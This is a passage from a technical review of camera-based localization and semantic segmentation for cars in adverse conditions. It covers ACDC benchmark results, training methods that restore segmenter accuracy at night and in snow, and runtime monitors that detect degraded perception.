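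Adding images of bad weather had a smaller effect. Replacing 10% of the training data with image pairs from ACDC, some of which show snow, raised RIPE's score in heavy snow from 68.9% to 69.9% within 25 cm but lowered it within 5 cm. ACDC has only 400 training images for each condition.

### Features from large self-supervised models

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are general-purpose image networks that Meta trained without human labels. During training, each network receives differently cropped and altered versions of the same photograph and learns to give them similar features. Similar objects in different photographs also end up with similar features, which therefore contain much information about object class, although nobody defined the classes.

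Both stages of a current localization system, image retrieval and matching, can use DINOv2 features. MegaLoc, the retrieval method in *ImLoc*'s Oxford tests, builds on DINOv2. RoMa finds approximate matches with DINOv2 features and refines them with a separate network that preserves more detail. Such a system uses semantic information without assigning pixels to classes.

Learned features blur the distinction between semantic and appearance-based localization. Cityscapes labels put each pixel in one of 19 classes, so two buildings get the same label, while a DINOv2 feature is a list of hundreds of numbers that can differ between them. The clusters that Larsson and colleagues learned fall in between, because they divide continuous features into discrete groups.

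*More Than Where You Are* (2026) suggests that a network can learn class information even when it is trained for localization. Its network learns to locate street-level photographs in aerial images. When the training heavily penalized matches between different objects of the same kind, the features separated the classes less clearly, which is another example of the trade-off between invariance and discriminative power.

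The contribution of the self-supervised features to accuracy is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues trained TraqPoint with three different base networks and measured how accurately it recovered the relative pose of pairs of MegaDepth photographs. The score was 54.5 with ResNet-50, an older network, 54.8 with DINOv2 and 55.8 with a version of DINOv3. Liu and colleagues attribute DINOv2's small gain to its lack of features at several scales. Without the sequence-based training, the score with DINOv3 fell to 52.0, so the method of choosing points mattered more than the base network. MegaDepth is not a day-night test, so the self-supervised features could help more at night.

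*FlatVPR* (2026) used features from a foundation model (a large network trained for general use) to correct a robot's measured motion on nine drives around a university campus, including drives in snow, summer and autumn. A single model, made from one drive in March, reduced the accumulated position error by about 84% on average, to 0.26–0.27 m. This shows that the features carry useful information about position across seasons, but not that they are better than other image features, because the comparison was with uncorrected motion. The drives come from the same campus collection that Schönberger and colleagues used, which has no night or rain images.

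### Teaching a feature about classes

SFD2, by Xue and colleagues, is the clearest test of whether semantic knowledge improves a learned feature. They used a segmenter's labels for the training images in three ways, but the finished network runs without a segmenter.

The first affects which points the network selects. The training target for each pixel is SuperPoint's detection score multiplied by a stability value for the class. The value is 1.0 for long-lasting objects such as buildings and traffic lights, 0.5 for trees and grass, and 0.1 for sky, water, vehicles and pedestrians. A tree corner with a score of 0.8 would have a target of 0.4, lower than that of a building corner with a score of 0.6. Since no value is zero, the network can still select points on trees when an image shows few buildings.

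The second use is in training the descriptors. One part pushes descriptors of different classes apart, and another ranks each point's true match above other points of the same class. This ranking preserves the differences between buildings that a class label alone discards. The third use makes the network's intermediate features resemble the segmenter's.

Xue and colleagues added these steps to the training one at a time and tested each version on the Aachen v1.1 night photographs.

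| Semantic training | Within 0.25 m | Within 0.5 m | Within 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Point selection | 72.8% | 88.5% | 99.5% |
| Descriptors | 74.9% | 89.5% | 99.0% |
| Point selection and descriptors | 75.9% | 89.0% | 99.5% |
| Both, and the segmenter's features | 78.0% | 92.1% | 99.5% |

The full training located 13 more photographs within 0.25 m than the version without semantics, and the two label-based steps alone located nine more. The gain of nine is significant at the 5% level only if the two versions had different results on at most 17 photographs, and the gain of 13 only if they had different results on at most 37. Within 5 m, the gain was two photographs because the version without semantics already located almost all of them.

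The experiment isolates the effect of the added training but does not show whether the class information caused it. Copying the segmenter's features also transfers other knowledge from a larger network. Comparing each point with others of the same class may help simply because it gives the network harder examples. A control with groups unrelated to object classes could separate these explanations, but the ablation does not include one.

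The training also avoids the main weakness of segmentation at night, because the segmenter never has to process a dark image. Xue and colleagues created artificial night images from daytime photographs and took the labels from the originals. They suggest that SFD2 is less vulnerable to segmentation errors at night because it runs without a segmenter.

A comparison with the group's earlier system, LBR, partly supports this. LBR recognizes individual buildings, not just the class "building", and matches points within each one, but it needs explicit labels while running. On the dry Oxford night, SFD2 placed 27.6%, 66.2% and 90.2% of the images within the three thresholds, compared with 24.9%, 62.3% and 86.1% for LBR. On the rainy night, LBR placed more images within 0.25 m than SFD2 did, 47.5% compared with 43.0%. Xue and colleagues attribute this to LBR's training on images altered to look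 like rainy nights. The choice of training images may therefore matter as much as whether the labels are explicit.

### Recent tests of explicit semantics

None of these recent experiments shows that explicit segmentation beats modern learned features for a car at night or in winter. *ImLoc*, Künzel and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues do not include a segmentation-based method for comparison. The controlled tests that vary semantic information cover other tasks and have mixed results.

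Semantic training helps when the map consists of classes. *MapLocNet* (2024) locates a car in a navigation map, which shows roads and buildings but not their appearance. Training the network to segment the scene as well substantially improved localization. *OSMLoc* (2024) performs a similar task with a single image, and did best with both semantic and geometric guidance. These gains don't show that labels would help a system whose map contains photographs.

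*How to Reduce Localization Ambiguity?* (2026) used a satellite image as the map and found that semantic training alone made every reported measure worse. Its network projects features from a street-level photograph onto a view from above, and classifying a feature correctly does not help if the network puts it in the wrong place. Training the network to place features correctly reduced the errors, and adding semantics after that reduced the average position and orientation errors further.

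Removing unstable features can help or harm, as it did with SIFT. *Semantic Masking and Visual Feature Matching for Robust Localization* (2024) tested a robot on the International Space Station with and without a filter that kept only the features on recognized objects. The filter helped most where the station's interior had changed, and in one case it prevented an upside-down pose estimate. On another recording it increased the error, because too few features remained to refine the pose.

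The closest recent comparison of labels with appearance comes from indoor scenes. *SG2Loc* (2026) ran the same particle filter with only class labels, only depth or only colour images, over sequences of only five images. Labels were best for finding the approximate position, with a median error of 0.66 m, compared with 0.96 m for depth. Colour was less accurate than labels on average but better for precise localization, as it most often came within 10 cm and 5 degrees of the true pose.

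## How segmenters degrade at night and in snow, and what training restores

Class labels can stabilize localization only if the segmenter assigns them consistently by day, at night and in snow. Researchers test this by comparing its output with hand-drawn labels for images from each condition. The main dataset for this is ACDC, by Sakaridis and colleagues, which has 1,006 nighttime images and 1,000 each of fog, rain and snow.

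The group recorded ACDC in Switzerland and labelled it with the 19 Cityscapes classes. Cityscapes also comes from central Europe, so if a network scores lower on ACDC, the weather, the light and the camera probably explain more of the drop than unfamiliar streets do. Of the 4,006 images, 1,600 are for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing, and each set comes from different places. The group kept only stretches where the condition was intense, and each recording contains only one condition. All the fog, rain and snow images were therefore taken in daytime, so ACDC can't measure how well a segmenter works on a snowy night.

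Two smaller collections cover only night. Dark Zurich has 201 labelled images, and Nighttime Driving has 50 with coarser labels. BDD100K, a larger general collection, has 345 labelled night images and 765 of snow, but Sakaridis and colleagues found severe errors in its labels.

### Labelling regions too dark to see

People can't reliably label a black patch of a night image from that image alone. The group therefore also drove the route of each ACDC recording in clear daylight and used GPS to match every image to a photograph from that drive. Annotators first labelled only the pixels they were sure of, then used the clear-day photograph and the original video to label what else they could and correct their mistakes. Annotating each image took 3.3 hours on average.

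Across ACDC, 84.9% of pixels kept their label from the first stage. Another 7.5% received or changed their label in the second stage, and ACDC marks these as invalid because the image alone does not show clearly what they are. The remaining 7.5% have no label and do not count toward any score, so published results leave out some of the hardest regions.

Ordinary mIoU forces the segmenter to guess the class of an invalid pixel. Uncertainty-aware scoring also allows it to give the pixel a low confidence. For a given confidence threshold, the score for one class is

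UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI).

TI (true invalid) counts the low-confidence pixels that people could not read, and FI (false invalid) counts those that people could read. The final score is an average over many thresholds.

Suppose an image has 1,000 building pixels, 200 of them too dark to read. The segmenter labels 750 of the readable ones correctly, gets all the dark ones wrong and labels nothing else as building. Its ordinary IoU is 75%. If it gives low confidence to exactly the 200 dark pixels, its UIoU is 950/1,000, or 95%. If it gives low confidence to all 1,000, its UIoU falls to 20%, so it can't raise its score by giving low confidence everywhere.

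Using segmenters' own confidence to locate invalid pixels did not improve their scores. DeepLabv3+, a widely used network, scored 59.2% on ACDC's night images without its confidence and 59.1% with it. Using the annotators' record of invalid pixels instead raised the score to 67.1%. In snow, the same substitution raised it only from 70.5% to 72.0%. Darkness therefore hides much more of the scene than snow does.

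### How far scores fall

The table gives mIoU on the ACDC test images for three networks. Sakaridis and colleagues tested each one after training on Cityscapes and again after training on all four ACDC conditions. The last column pools the pixels from all the conditions, so it is not the average of the other columns.

| Network and training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
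| RefineNet, Cityscapes | 46.4% | 29.0% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | 45.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 41.6% |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% | 35.3% |
| RefineNet, ACDC | 65.7% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| DeepLabv3+, ACDC | 69.1% | 60.9% | 74.1% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| HRNet, ACDC | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 75.0% |

HRNet scored 80.4% on Cityscapes itself, so it lost more than half its score on ACDC and about three quarters at night. It also did worse on ACDC than the older RefineNet, so a higher score in clear weather does not guarantee a higher score in bad weather. The drop came from the training images, not the network's capacity. After training on both collections, HRNet scored 74.8% on ACDC and 81.2% on Cityscapes, so it lost no accuracy in clear weather.

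Newer designs alone do not remove the problem. *Semantic Prism* (2026) applied networks trained on Cityscapes to ACDC's validation images without adaptation. A small version of SegFormer scored 46.5% and a small version of Mask2Former scored 49.7%. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average.

### Which classes fail

Averages over 19 classes hide failures on individual classes, which affect localization and collision avoidance differently. The next table gives the per-class IoU of RefineNet, the most accurate of the three networks before training on ACDC.

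| Class | Night, trained on Cityscapes | Night, trained on ACDC | Snow, trained on Cityscapes | Snow, trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 66.5% | 93.5% | 61.0% | 90.2% |
| Sidewalk | 24.0% | 70.9% | 25.5% | 65.7% |
| Building | 50.3% | 80.3% | 73.7% | 86.5% |
| Pole | 26.4% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 57.8% |
| Vegetation | 44.2% | 69.2% | 71.3% | 89.2% |
| Terrain | 21.6% | 31.9% | 0.9% | 44.5% |
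| Sky | 0.1% | 78.0% | 92.7% | 97.0% |
| Person | 40.8% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 73.8% |
| Rider | 24.8% | 35.4% | 14.7% | 46.0% |
| Car | 57.4% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 88.4% |
| Bicycle | 19.1% | 46.8% | 38.5% | 60.3% |

The first seven rows matter most for localization. The share of a class's pixels that the segmenter labels correctly is at least as high as its IoU, because false positives also lower IoU. RefineNet therefore labeled at least half of the building pixels correctly at night without special training, which fits the earlier result that noisy labels can still help. But RefineNet hardly separated road from sidewalk in either condition, which leaves localization without a clear road edge to rely on. IoU for poles stayed below 60% even after training.

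Mislabeling the night sky could also affect a particle filter, even though its map has no points in the sky. If the camera's estimated pitch is wrong, treetop points from the map are projected onto the sky in the image. By day, the segmenter labels that area "sky", which doesn't match the treetop points and so counts against the wrong pose. If it labels the sky as vegetation at night, the wrong pose fits as well as the true one.

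In snow, terrain had an IoU of only 0.9% without special training. Terrain includes the snowy verge from the earlier example, where a repeated error pulled the estimated position sideways. Training on ACDC raised the class's IoU to 44.5%, still the lowest in the table for snow. Sakaridis and colleagues also found that road and sidewalk were harder to label in snow than in other conditions, even for networks trained on snow, and attribute this to their similar appearance under snow cover. IoU does not show whether such errors are scattered or continue along a whole street.

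For collision avoidance, people and vehicles matter most. A localization map leaves them out, so missing a pedestrian hardly affects the pose but could cause a crash. After training on ACDC, RefineNet reached a nighttime IoU of 61.0% for people and 35.4% for riders. IoU measures how well the outlines overlap rather than how often people are detected, so a segmenter can find a distant pedestrian and still score much lower because its outline is a few pixels off. The result for trucks is a clearer warning, with a nighttime IoU of only 11.6% even after training.

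### Making matched pixels agree

The correspondence training of Larsson and colleagues, mentioned earlier, tries to repair the segmenter without labelling many new images. For *N* pairs of pixels that show the same point in two conditions, the penalty for disagreement is

*L*corr = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ).

Here *k*ᵢ is the class that the network considers most likely for the *i*-th point in the reference image, which comes from the drive with the most favourable conditions. The term *p*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ) is the probability that it gives this class in the other image. If it takes a point for road by day but gives road a probability of only 0.2 at night, that point adds 1.61 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, the point adds only 0.11. Training minimizes

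*L* = *L*sup + λ *L*corr,

where *L*sup is the usual penalty for errors on labelled images. The group tried values of λ from 0.01 to 5 and chose 1. They also tested a softer penalty, which only required the network's internal features at the two pixels to be similar.

Descriptors would often fail to find such pairs across seasons, so the group matched geometry instead. They built a dense 3D point cloud for each drive, from photographs in Pittsburgh and from lidar in Oxford, and placed each city's clouds in a shared coordinate system. Two points matched if each was the other's nearest neighbour and the gap between them was less than 1% of their distance from the camera (10 cm at 10 m). Projecting the matched points into the photographs gave the matching pixels. The Pittsburgh dataset has 28,766 image pairs and the Oxford one 6,511, each with thousands of matches.

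This teaches the network about fixed surfaces only. The sky has no 3D points, and the training discards any point that the network assigns to a moving class, such as car or person. In the Oxford night examples, the trained network still mislabelled the sky and cars. The network also learns any mistakes in the reference labels, because the penalty treats those labels as correct. Consistent mistakes are acceptable for localization, but not for understanding the scene.

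The table shows how the mIoU changed with each addition to the training.

| Training | Pittsburgh, 33 test images | Oxford, 27 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 31.2% | 22.2% |
| Cityscapes and local labelled images | 73.6% | 45.8% |
| The same, with matched pixels | 79.3% | 53.8% |
| Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas | 77.4% | 46.8% |
| Both collections and local labelled images | 82.8% | 51.2% |
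| The same, with matched pixels | 85.9% | 59.4% |

Most of the improvement over training on Cityscapes alone came from the few roughly labelled local images, which took about two hours to label. The matched pixels then added 3.1 to 8.2 points across all four comparisons, but one version of the softer penalty lowered the first Pittsburgh score from 73.6% to 72.4%.

The test sets are too small to establish the size of these gains. Suppose a class appears in only three of the 27 Oxford images, and recognizing one more object raises its IoU by 30 points. With ten classes in the average, that object alone would raise the mIoU by 3 points. The Oxford images cover about ten conditions, or fewer than three images per condition on average. The paper gives no separate score for night.

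The gains were also mostly local. On WildDash, a varied collection of difficult driving images, matched pixels from Pittsburgh raised the score of the Cityscapes-based network from 37.0% to 39.6%. When training already included Mapillary Vistas, the network with Oxford labels and matches scored slightly lower (48.5%) than the one without Oxford data (49.2%). Preparing each set of matches took about 30 hours of manual work, compared with an estimated 28,200 hours to label Mapillary Vistas. The method can therefore adapt a segmenter to a known route with little manual work, but varied labels work better on unfamiliar roads.

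### Learning from unlabelled images

Unlabelled night images are easy to collect, so many groups train on them alongside labelled daytime images, an approach called unsupervised domain adaptation. In one form, self-training, the network predicts labels for the night images and then trains on these pseudo-labels. The network has therefore trained on the target condition, and usually on images from the target camera and region.

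Adaptation worked poorly when ACDC appeared. Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods on one network, DeepLabv2. Without adaptation, the network scored 38.0% across all conditions, and most of the methods failed to improve on that. The best reached 45.7%, less than the 47.1% the same network achieved with only 100 labelled ACDC images.

Self-training can reinforce a network's errors, as the night results illustrate. BDL, which combines self-training with a method that makes day and night features more alike, raised the night mIoU from 30.1% to 33.8%, but the IoU of the sky fell from 2.9% to 0.2%. A network that mislabels nearly all of the night sky produces pseudo-labels with the same mistake and then trains on them.

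Later methods control the pseudo-labels better. In *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut objects of certain classes out of a Cityscapes image and paste them onto an adverse-weather image. The pasted pixels have correct labels, and the rest of the image keeps its pseudo-labels. During training, a second network learns which classes to paste next. It is rewarded when features are similar in both conditions but differ between classes.

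With DeepLabv2, this method reached 58.7% on ACDC, more than the 55.3% that Sakaridis and colleagues had obtained from DeepLabv2 with all 1,600 training labels. The training procedures differ, so this doesn't mean that pseudo-labels are better than real ones. With HRDA, a stronger system, the method reached 72.9%. Only a small part of that score comes from the new way of choosing classes, which added 1.6 points to an existing method's 71.1% on the validation images.

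In *Ultra*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one network to restore images and another to segment them, with each guiding the other. They warn that restoration can invent plausible structures where the image holds too little information, and that the segmenter then labels these with high confidence. Their method therefore estimates whether each exchange of information between the networks helps before passing it on. It reached 73.0% on ACDC, though the exchanges added only 0.6 points in a test with a smaller network. They call the result state of the art, but their comparison omits WA²Net, a 2025 method that reached 73.8% according to Leta and colleagues.

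Progress at night is less clear. On Dark Zurich's validation images, HRDA scored 42.1%, while both of the 2026 methods scored 52.8%. After adapting to Dark Zurich, the two also tied on Nighttime Driving, at 59.3%. Nighttime Driving is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar streets because neither method had trained on images from that collection, but its 50 test images are too few to distinguish methods that differ by a point or two.

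### Large pretrained models and unseen conditions

Large self-supervised models such as DINOv2 were trained on far more varied photographs than those in Cityscapes, so they offer a better starting point for adaptation. *ICM* (2026) adapts a DINO model to ACDC with unlabelled images and reports the highest score in its comparison. The gains came mainly from fog and snow. The method did less well on the night images of ACDC and Dark Zurich, and the paper suggests this may be because it confuses classes such as sky and vegetation in severe darkness.

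Domain generalization is harder because the network sees no images of the target condition before testing. Wang, Li and colleagues state that such networks still lose considerable accuracy in bad weather, but their tables include no recent domain generalization method.

Sakaridis and colleagues measured transfer between conditions by training DeepLabv3+ on one ACDC condition at a time. On night images, the network trained on Cityscapes scored 25.0%, the one trained on snow 38.0%, the one trained on rain 46.0% and the one trained on night 59.2%. On snow images, the night-trained network scored 49.6% and the snow-trained one 70.5%. Training on one adverse condition therefore helped with others, but less than training on the condition itself. Some of this transfer may have come from training on images from the same kind of camera.

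Artificial weather is another substitute for real examples, but a high score on it can be a poor guide to performance in real weather. Leta and colleagues trained their network, LiDSeg, on Cityscapes images with added fog. One version scored 74.3% on dense artificial fog, but only 53.4% and 52.4% on two collections of real fog images that were not used in training. The real images also show different streets, so the difference in fog may not explain the whole drop.

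### Training on labelled night and snow images

Training with labels from the target condition still gives the best results in these comparisons. The table gives mIoU on the ACDC test images, grouped by the ACDC data used to train each network. The scores for WA²Net, Mask2Former and ViT-Adapter come from Leta and colleagues.

| ACDC images in training | Network or method | All | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
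| None | RefineNet | 43.7% | 29.0% | 43.3% |
| Unlabelled | HRDA | 68.0% | – | – |
| Unlabelled | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 72.9% | – | – |
| Unlabelled | *Ultra* | 73.0% | – | – |
| Unlabelled | WA²Net | 73.8% | – | – |
| Labelled | HRNet | 75.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% |
| Labelled | LiDSeg | 75.1% | 64.6% | 77.2% |
| Labelled | Mask2Former | 77.3% | – | – |
| Labelled | ViT-Adapter | 78.4% | – | – |

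WA²Net and LiDSeg differ by little more than a point in mIoU, but their scores differ more on the classes that matter for localization. LiDSeg reached 66.3% for poles and 80.5% for sidewalks, compared with 57.5% and 77.1% for WA²Net. WA²Net was about 10 points better on trucks and buses. Because the networks have different designs, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

LiDSeg is small enough to run in a car, and it processed about 93 reduced-size images per second on a computer built for vehicles and robots. An extra branch in the network first learns to reconstruct clear images from artificially foggy ones. Training then continues with ACDC labels, without the part of the branch that produces the reconstruction. In a test with a smaller base network, adding the branch raised the score on ACDC's validation images from 56.0% to 67.0%, and the reconstruction training raised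 it to 73.6%.

Night remained the hardest condition, with scores almost 13 points below those for snow. Leta and colleagues attribute this to sensor noise, uneven artificial light and the lack of fine detail to recover. Training on all four conditions together helped more than training on one, raising the night score by as much as 12 points over a version trained only on night images. A separate segmenter for each condition is therefore not necessarily safer, and the car would also have to choose the right one.

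For localization, labelled training data largely restores the segmentation of large surfaces. HRNet reached 95.7% for road and 86.2% for building at night, and 94.4% and 91.5% in snow. It did worse on vegetation at night (75.3%) and on poles both at night (59.2%) and in snow (70.2%). The test images came from the same country and camera as the training images and covered single conditions, so these results probably overstate how well the network would work elsewhere.

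### Updating the network while driving

All of these methods finish training before the car sets out, whereas test-time adaptation keeps updating the network on images captured during driving. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for conditions that keep changing. The network receives no labels and no signal that night has fallen or snow has begun. It usually has no access to its original training data, and it can make only one update per batch of images.

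Without labels, the network has to generate its own training signal. TENT, an early method, reduces the entropy of the output, a measure of how undecided the network is between classes:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of class *c*. To do so, TENT adjusts only the network's normalization layers, which rescale the values passed from one layer to the next.

Entropy falls when the network becomes more certain, whether or not it is right. Suppose the network gives a patch of night sky a 60% probability of being vegetation and a 40% probability of being sky, which gives an entropy of 0.67. Raising vegetation to 90% reduces the entropy to 0.33. Correcting the label would mean passing through an even split, where entropy peaks at 0.69. An update that follows the falling entropy therefore pushes the network further toward the wrong label.

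Adapting a network on its own guesses while driving is most dangerous at night, when it makes the most errors. Correct guesses can improve the network, but wrong ones can leave it less accurate than if it had not adapted at all. Maharana and colleagues note that early errors can build up over later updates. The network can also lose what it learned in its original training, so a long night drive could make it less accurate the next morning. Some methods limit the damage by restoring part of the original network or averaging its successive versions.

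A network that changes while in use is also harder to assure. Tests before release apply to the original version, and Maharana and colleagues point out that adaptation can destroy the properties those tests confirmed. Two cars that start with identical software can end up with different segmenters because they drove on different roads. A developer would have to test the update rule, rather than one fixed network, over many possible sequences of weather and streets, including ones that cause harmful updates.

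Changing the car's segmenter can also cause problems for localization, because its labels may no longer match those in the map, even where the new labels are more accurate. A developer can avoid this by collecting the difficult images, retraining the network offline, relabelling the map with the new version and testing both before release. The segmenter then stays fixed between releases, so it can't adapt to a condition that the car first meets on the road.

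## Tests of methods that detect degraded perception while driving

No segmenter works in every condition, so the car needs a runtime monitor, a component that estimates during the drive whether the segmenter's output is reliable. A monitor's detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that trigger one. Lowering the risk-score threshold for an alarm raises both rates. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

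A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose the segmenter fails on 1% of images, and the monitor detects 95% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which implies an AUROC of about 0.95 or more. Out of 100,000 images, 950 failures trigger an alarm, but so do 4,950 correct outputs, so 84% of the alarms are false. At 15 images per second, the monitor raises a false alarm every 1.3 seconds on average. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), which monitors the segmentation of surgical video, warns of the same problem where failures are rare.

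### The segmenter's own confidence

The cheapest monitor uses numbers the segmenter already computes. For each pixel, the network gives every class *c* a score *z*(*c*) and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*(*c*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*k*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over all classes *k* and the temperature *T* is normally 1. The highest probability is the network's confidence. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts pixels into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If half the pixels have 95% confidence and 95% accuracy, and the other half have 90% confidence but only 60% accuracy, the ECE is 15%.

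Calibration worsens much more than accuracy when conditions change. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested a range of networks trained on Cityscapes. Relative to the best network on Cityscapes, segmentation error (100% minus the mIoU) grew about twofold for recent networks and threefold for older ones when they were tested on ACDC. Calibration error, measured against a similar baseline, grew about 40-fold for all of them.

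The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the class scores by a number *T* chosen using images with known labels. If two classes score 4 and 0, raising *T* from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 98% to 88% without changing the chosen class. But a temperature that suits clear days can be too low at night. De Jorge and colleagues found that, after this correction, calibration was still far worse on ACDC than on Cityscapes. A small network that predicts a separate temperature for each pixel worked better, even though it was trained only on Cityscapes images.

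*DA-Cal* (2026) measured calibration on ACDC for two systems that use unlabelled images to adapt a segmenter trained on Cityscapes. Its version of expected calibration error (ECE) weights all classes equally, so its values can't be compared with those in other papers.

| Calibration error on ACDC | DAFormer | MIC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Cityscapes only | 32.7% | 25.8% |
| Adapted to ACDC | 22.8% | 18.9% |
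| Adapted, temperature chosen on Cityscapes | 20.2% | 15.7% |
| Adapted, ensemble | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| Adapted, *DA-Cal*'s correction | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| Trained with ACDC labels | 12.6% | 8.8% |

Adaptation and correction together more than halved the error, but they required images from the new conditions. Even training with ACDC labels left an error of about 9% or more.

A badly calibrated network may still detect its errors with a high AUROC, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. On ACDC's validation images, the ordinary confidence of *Semantic Prism* separated wrong pixels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.890, and a separate risk score for the same labels reached 0.908. Some confident errors still received a low risk score, so a threshold on that score can't catch them.

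Confidence is also a weak signal that a whole image is unfamiliar. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect dense artificial fog from the entropy of a Cityscapes-trained segmenter's class probabilities. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this method detected only 10% of the foggy images.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting points, so disagreement between them lowers the confidence. In the *DA-Cal* comparison, this improved calibration more than a temperature chosen on Cityscapes did, but running several networks takes several times as much computation. Monte Carlo dropout, a related method, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. In simulated scenes with the sun 5 degrees below the horizon, *On the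 Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) found that Monte Carlo dropout identified misclassified pixels better than ordinary confidence, which was too high.

Earlier benchmarks gave different results on how far ensembles can be trusted. According to the review in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), ensembles were the most robust method under changed conditions in one benchmark, and five networks were enough. In another, they were slightly better than the alternatives, but no method's uncertainty rose enough as conditions worsened. Networks trained on the same daytime images can all make the same mistake at night, and comparing their outputs then won't reveal it.

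These comparisons mostly concern calibration, but *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also measured error detection, as the share of misclassified pixels where the segmenter was uncertain. In artificial fog, an ensemble variant did best on this measure. Augmenting the test images and averaging the results gave the highest mIoU but noticeably worse uncertainty estimates, which made this method harder to monitor.

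### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another approach checks whether the camera image resembles the training images, without using the segmenter's output. Keser and colleagues used a large pretrained network to extract between several hundred and 1,536 features from each image. They fitted a probability distribution to the features of the training images. A new image with a low probability under this distribution triggers an alarm.

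For the ACDC test, the familiar images included the dataset's clear-weather photographs, so the detector could not succeed just by recognizing a different camera. The table gives the share of adverse images missed at a false-alarm rate of 5%. All three detectors modelled the features with a normalizing flow, a network that transforms them into a standard bell-shaped distribution.

| Pretrained network | Fog and night | Rain | Snow |
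|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 2% and 8% | 35% | 4% |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 4% and 23% | 22% | 3% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 31% and 46% | 58% | 28% |

The best detectors recognized most fog, night and snow images, but performance depended heavily on which pretrained network they used. Rain was harder to detect, perhaps because the ACDC images show wet streets without drops on the lens.

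*Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) classified every image in Dark Zurich and Nighttime Driving as adverse, but a clock and a light sensor could do nearly the same. A detector that flags every night image can't identify the ones that a segmenter trained for night gets wrong.

An image's unfamiliarity partly predicts segmentation errors. Keser and colleagues ranked images of Indian roads by their similarity to Cityscapes and tested a Cityscapes-trained segmenter on them. Its mIoU was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter most similar to Cityscapes. Discarding the other three quarters therefore raised mIoU by only 5.8 points, and the segmenter still made many errors on the images that looked familiar.

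The segmenter's average confidence can also be used to detect unfamiliar images. De Jorge and colleagues found that segmenters with a higher mIoU were generally worse at this, and that a small, older network did best. A car maker that switches to a more accurate segmenter therefore has to test the detector again.

### Predicting segmentation quality

A monitor can instead learn directly from examples of failure. *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Colling and colleagues, 2018) introduced MetaSeg, which examines each connected region that the segmenter assigned to a single class. It uses the region's size and the spread of its class probabilities to predict whether the region overlaps a real object of that class at all, with an AUROC of up to 0.916.

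Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, tested how well such predictors transfer to bad conditions. They trained an adapted MetaSeg and a simpler predictor on 300 Cityscapes images, then applied both to ACDC. For DeepLabV3, both predictors did worse on ACDC's bad-weather images than on other clear-weather Cityscapes images. MetaSeg was slightly better than the simpler predictor on Cityscapes (AUROC 0.842 versus 0.838) but worse on ACDC (0.707 versus 0.747).

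The group also had the monitor reject the riskiest 10% of regions in each image and accept the rest. With the simpler predictor, 24.5% of the accepted regions were failures on Cityscapes and 56.8% on ACDC. In one night image with 241 regions, MetaSeg accepted 217, of which 164 were failures. Even if all 24 rejected regions were failures, it would have detected only 24 of 188, or 13%. Rejecting only 10% of regions misses most failures when most regions are wrong. A patch of a few pixels counts as much as a whole building in these percentages, so they overstate how much of the image was wrong. They also leave out objects that the segmenter missed entirely, such as a pedestrian it labelled as road.

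Monitors may gain little from access to a network's internal features. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors for LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car from seven cameras. A monitor that used only the finished lane map predicted large geometric errors with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.780 for one that used the network's internal features. Combining the two brought no clear gain. The monitor flagged a third of the 4,439 test images. Their average error was 0.65 m, compared with 0.43 m for the others, so the monitor picked out worse images but did not show that the rest were safe.

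### Checking labels against the map

A car with a labelled map can predict what its camera should see and compare this with the segmenter's labels. Widespread disagreement suggests that the segmenter, the map or the pose is wrong. Stenborg and colleagues saw such disagreement in some of their failures.

The comparison becomes circular if the software computed the pose from the same labels, because it chose that pose for its agreement with them. The invented example of the particle filter shows the consequences. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when fewer than 65% of the map points match:

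| Invented case | Matches at true pose | Result | Matches at wrong pose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | Correctly silent | 60% | Correct alarm |
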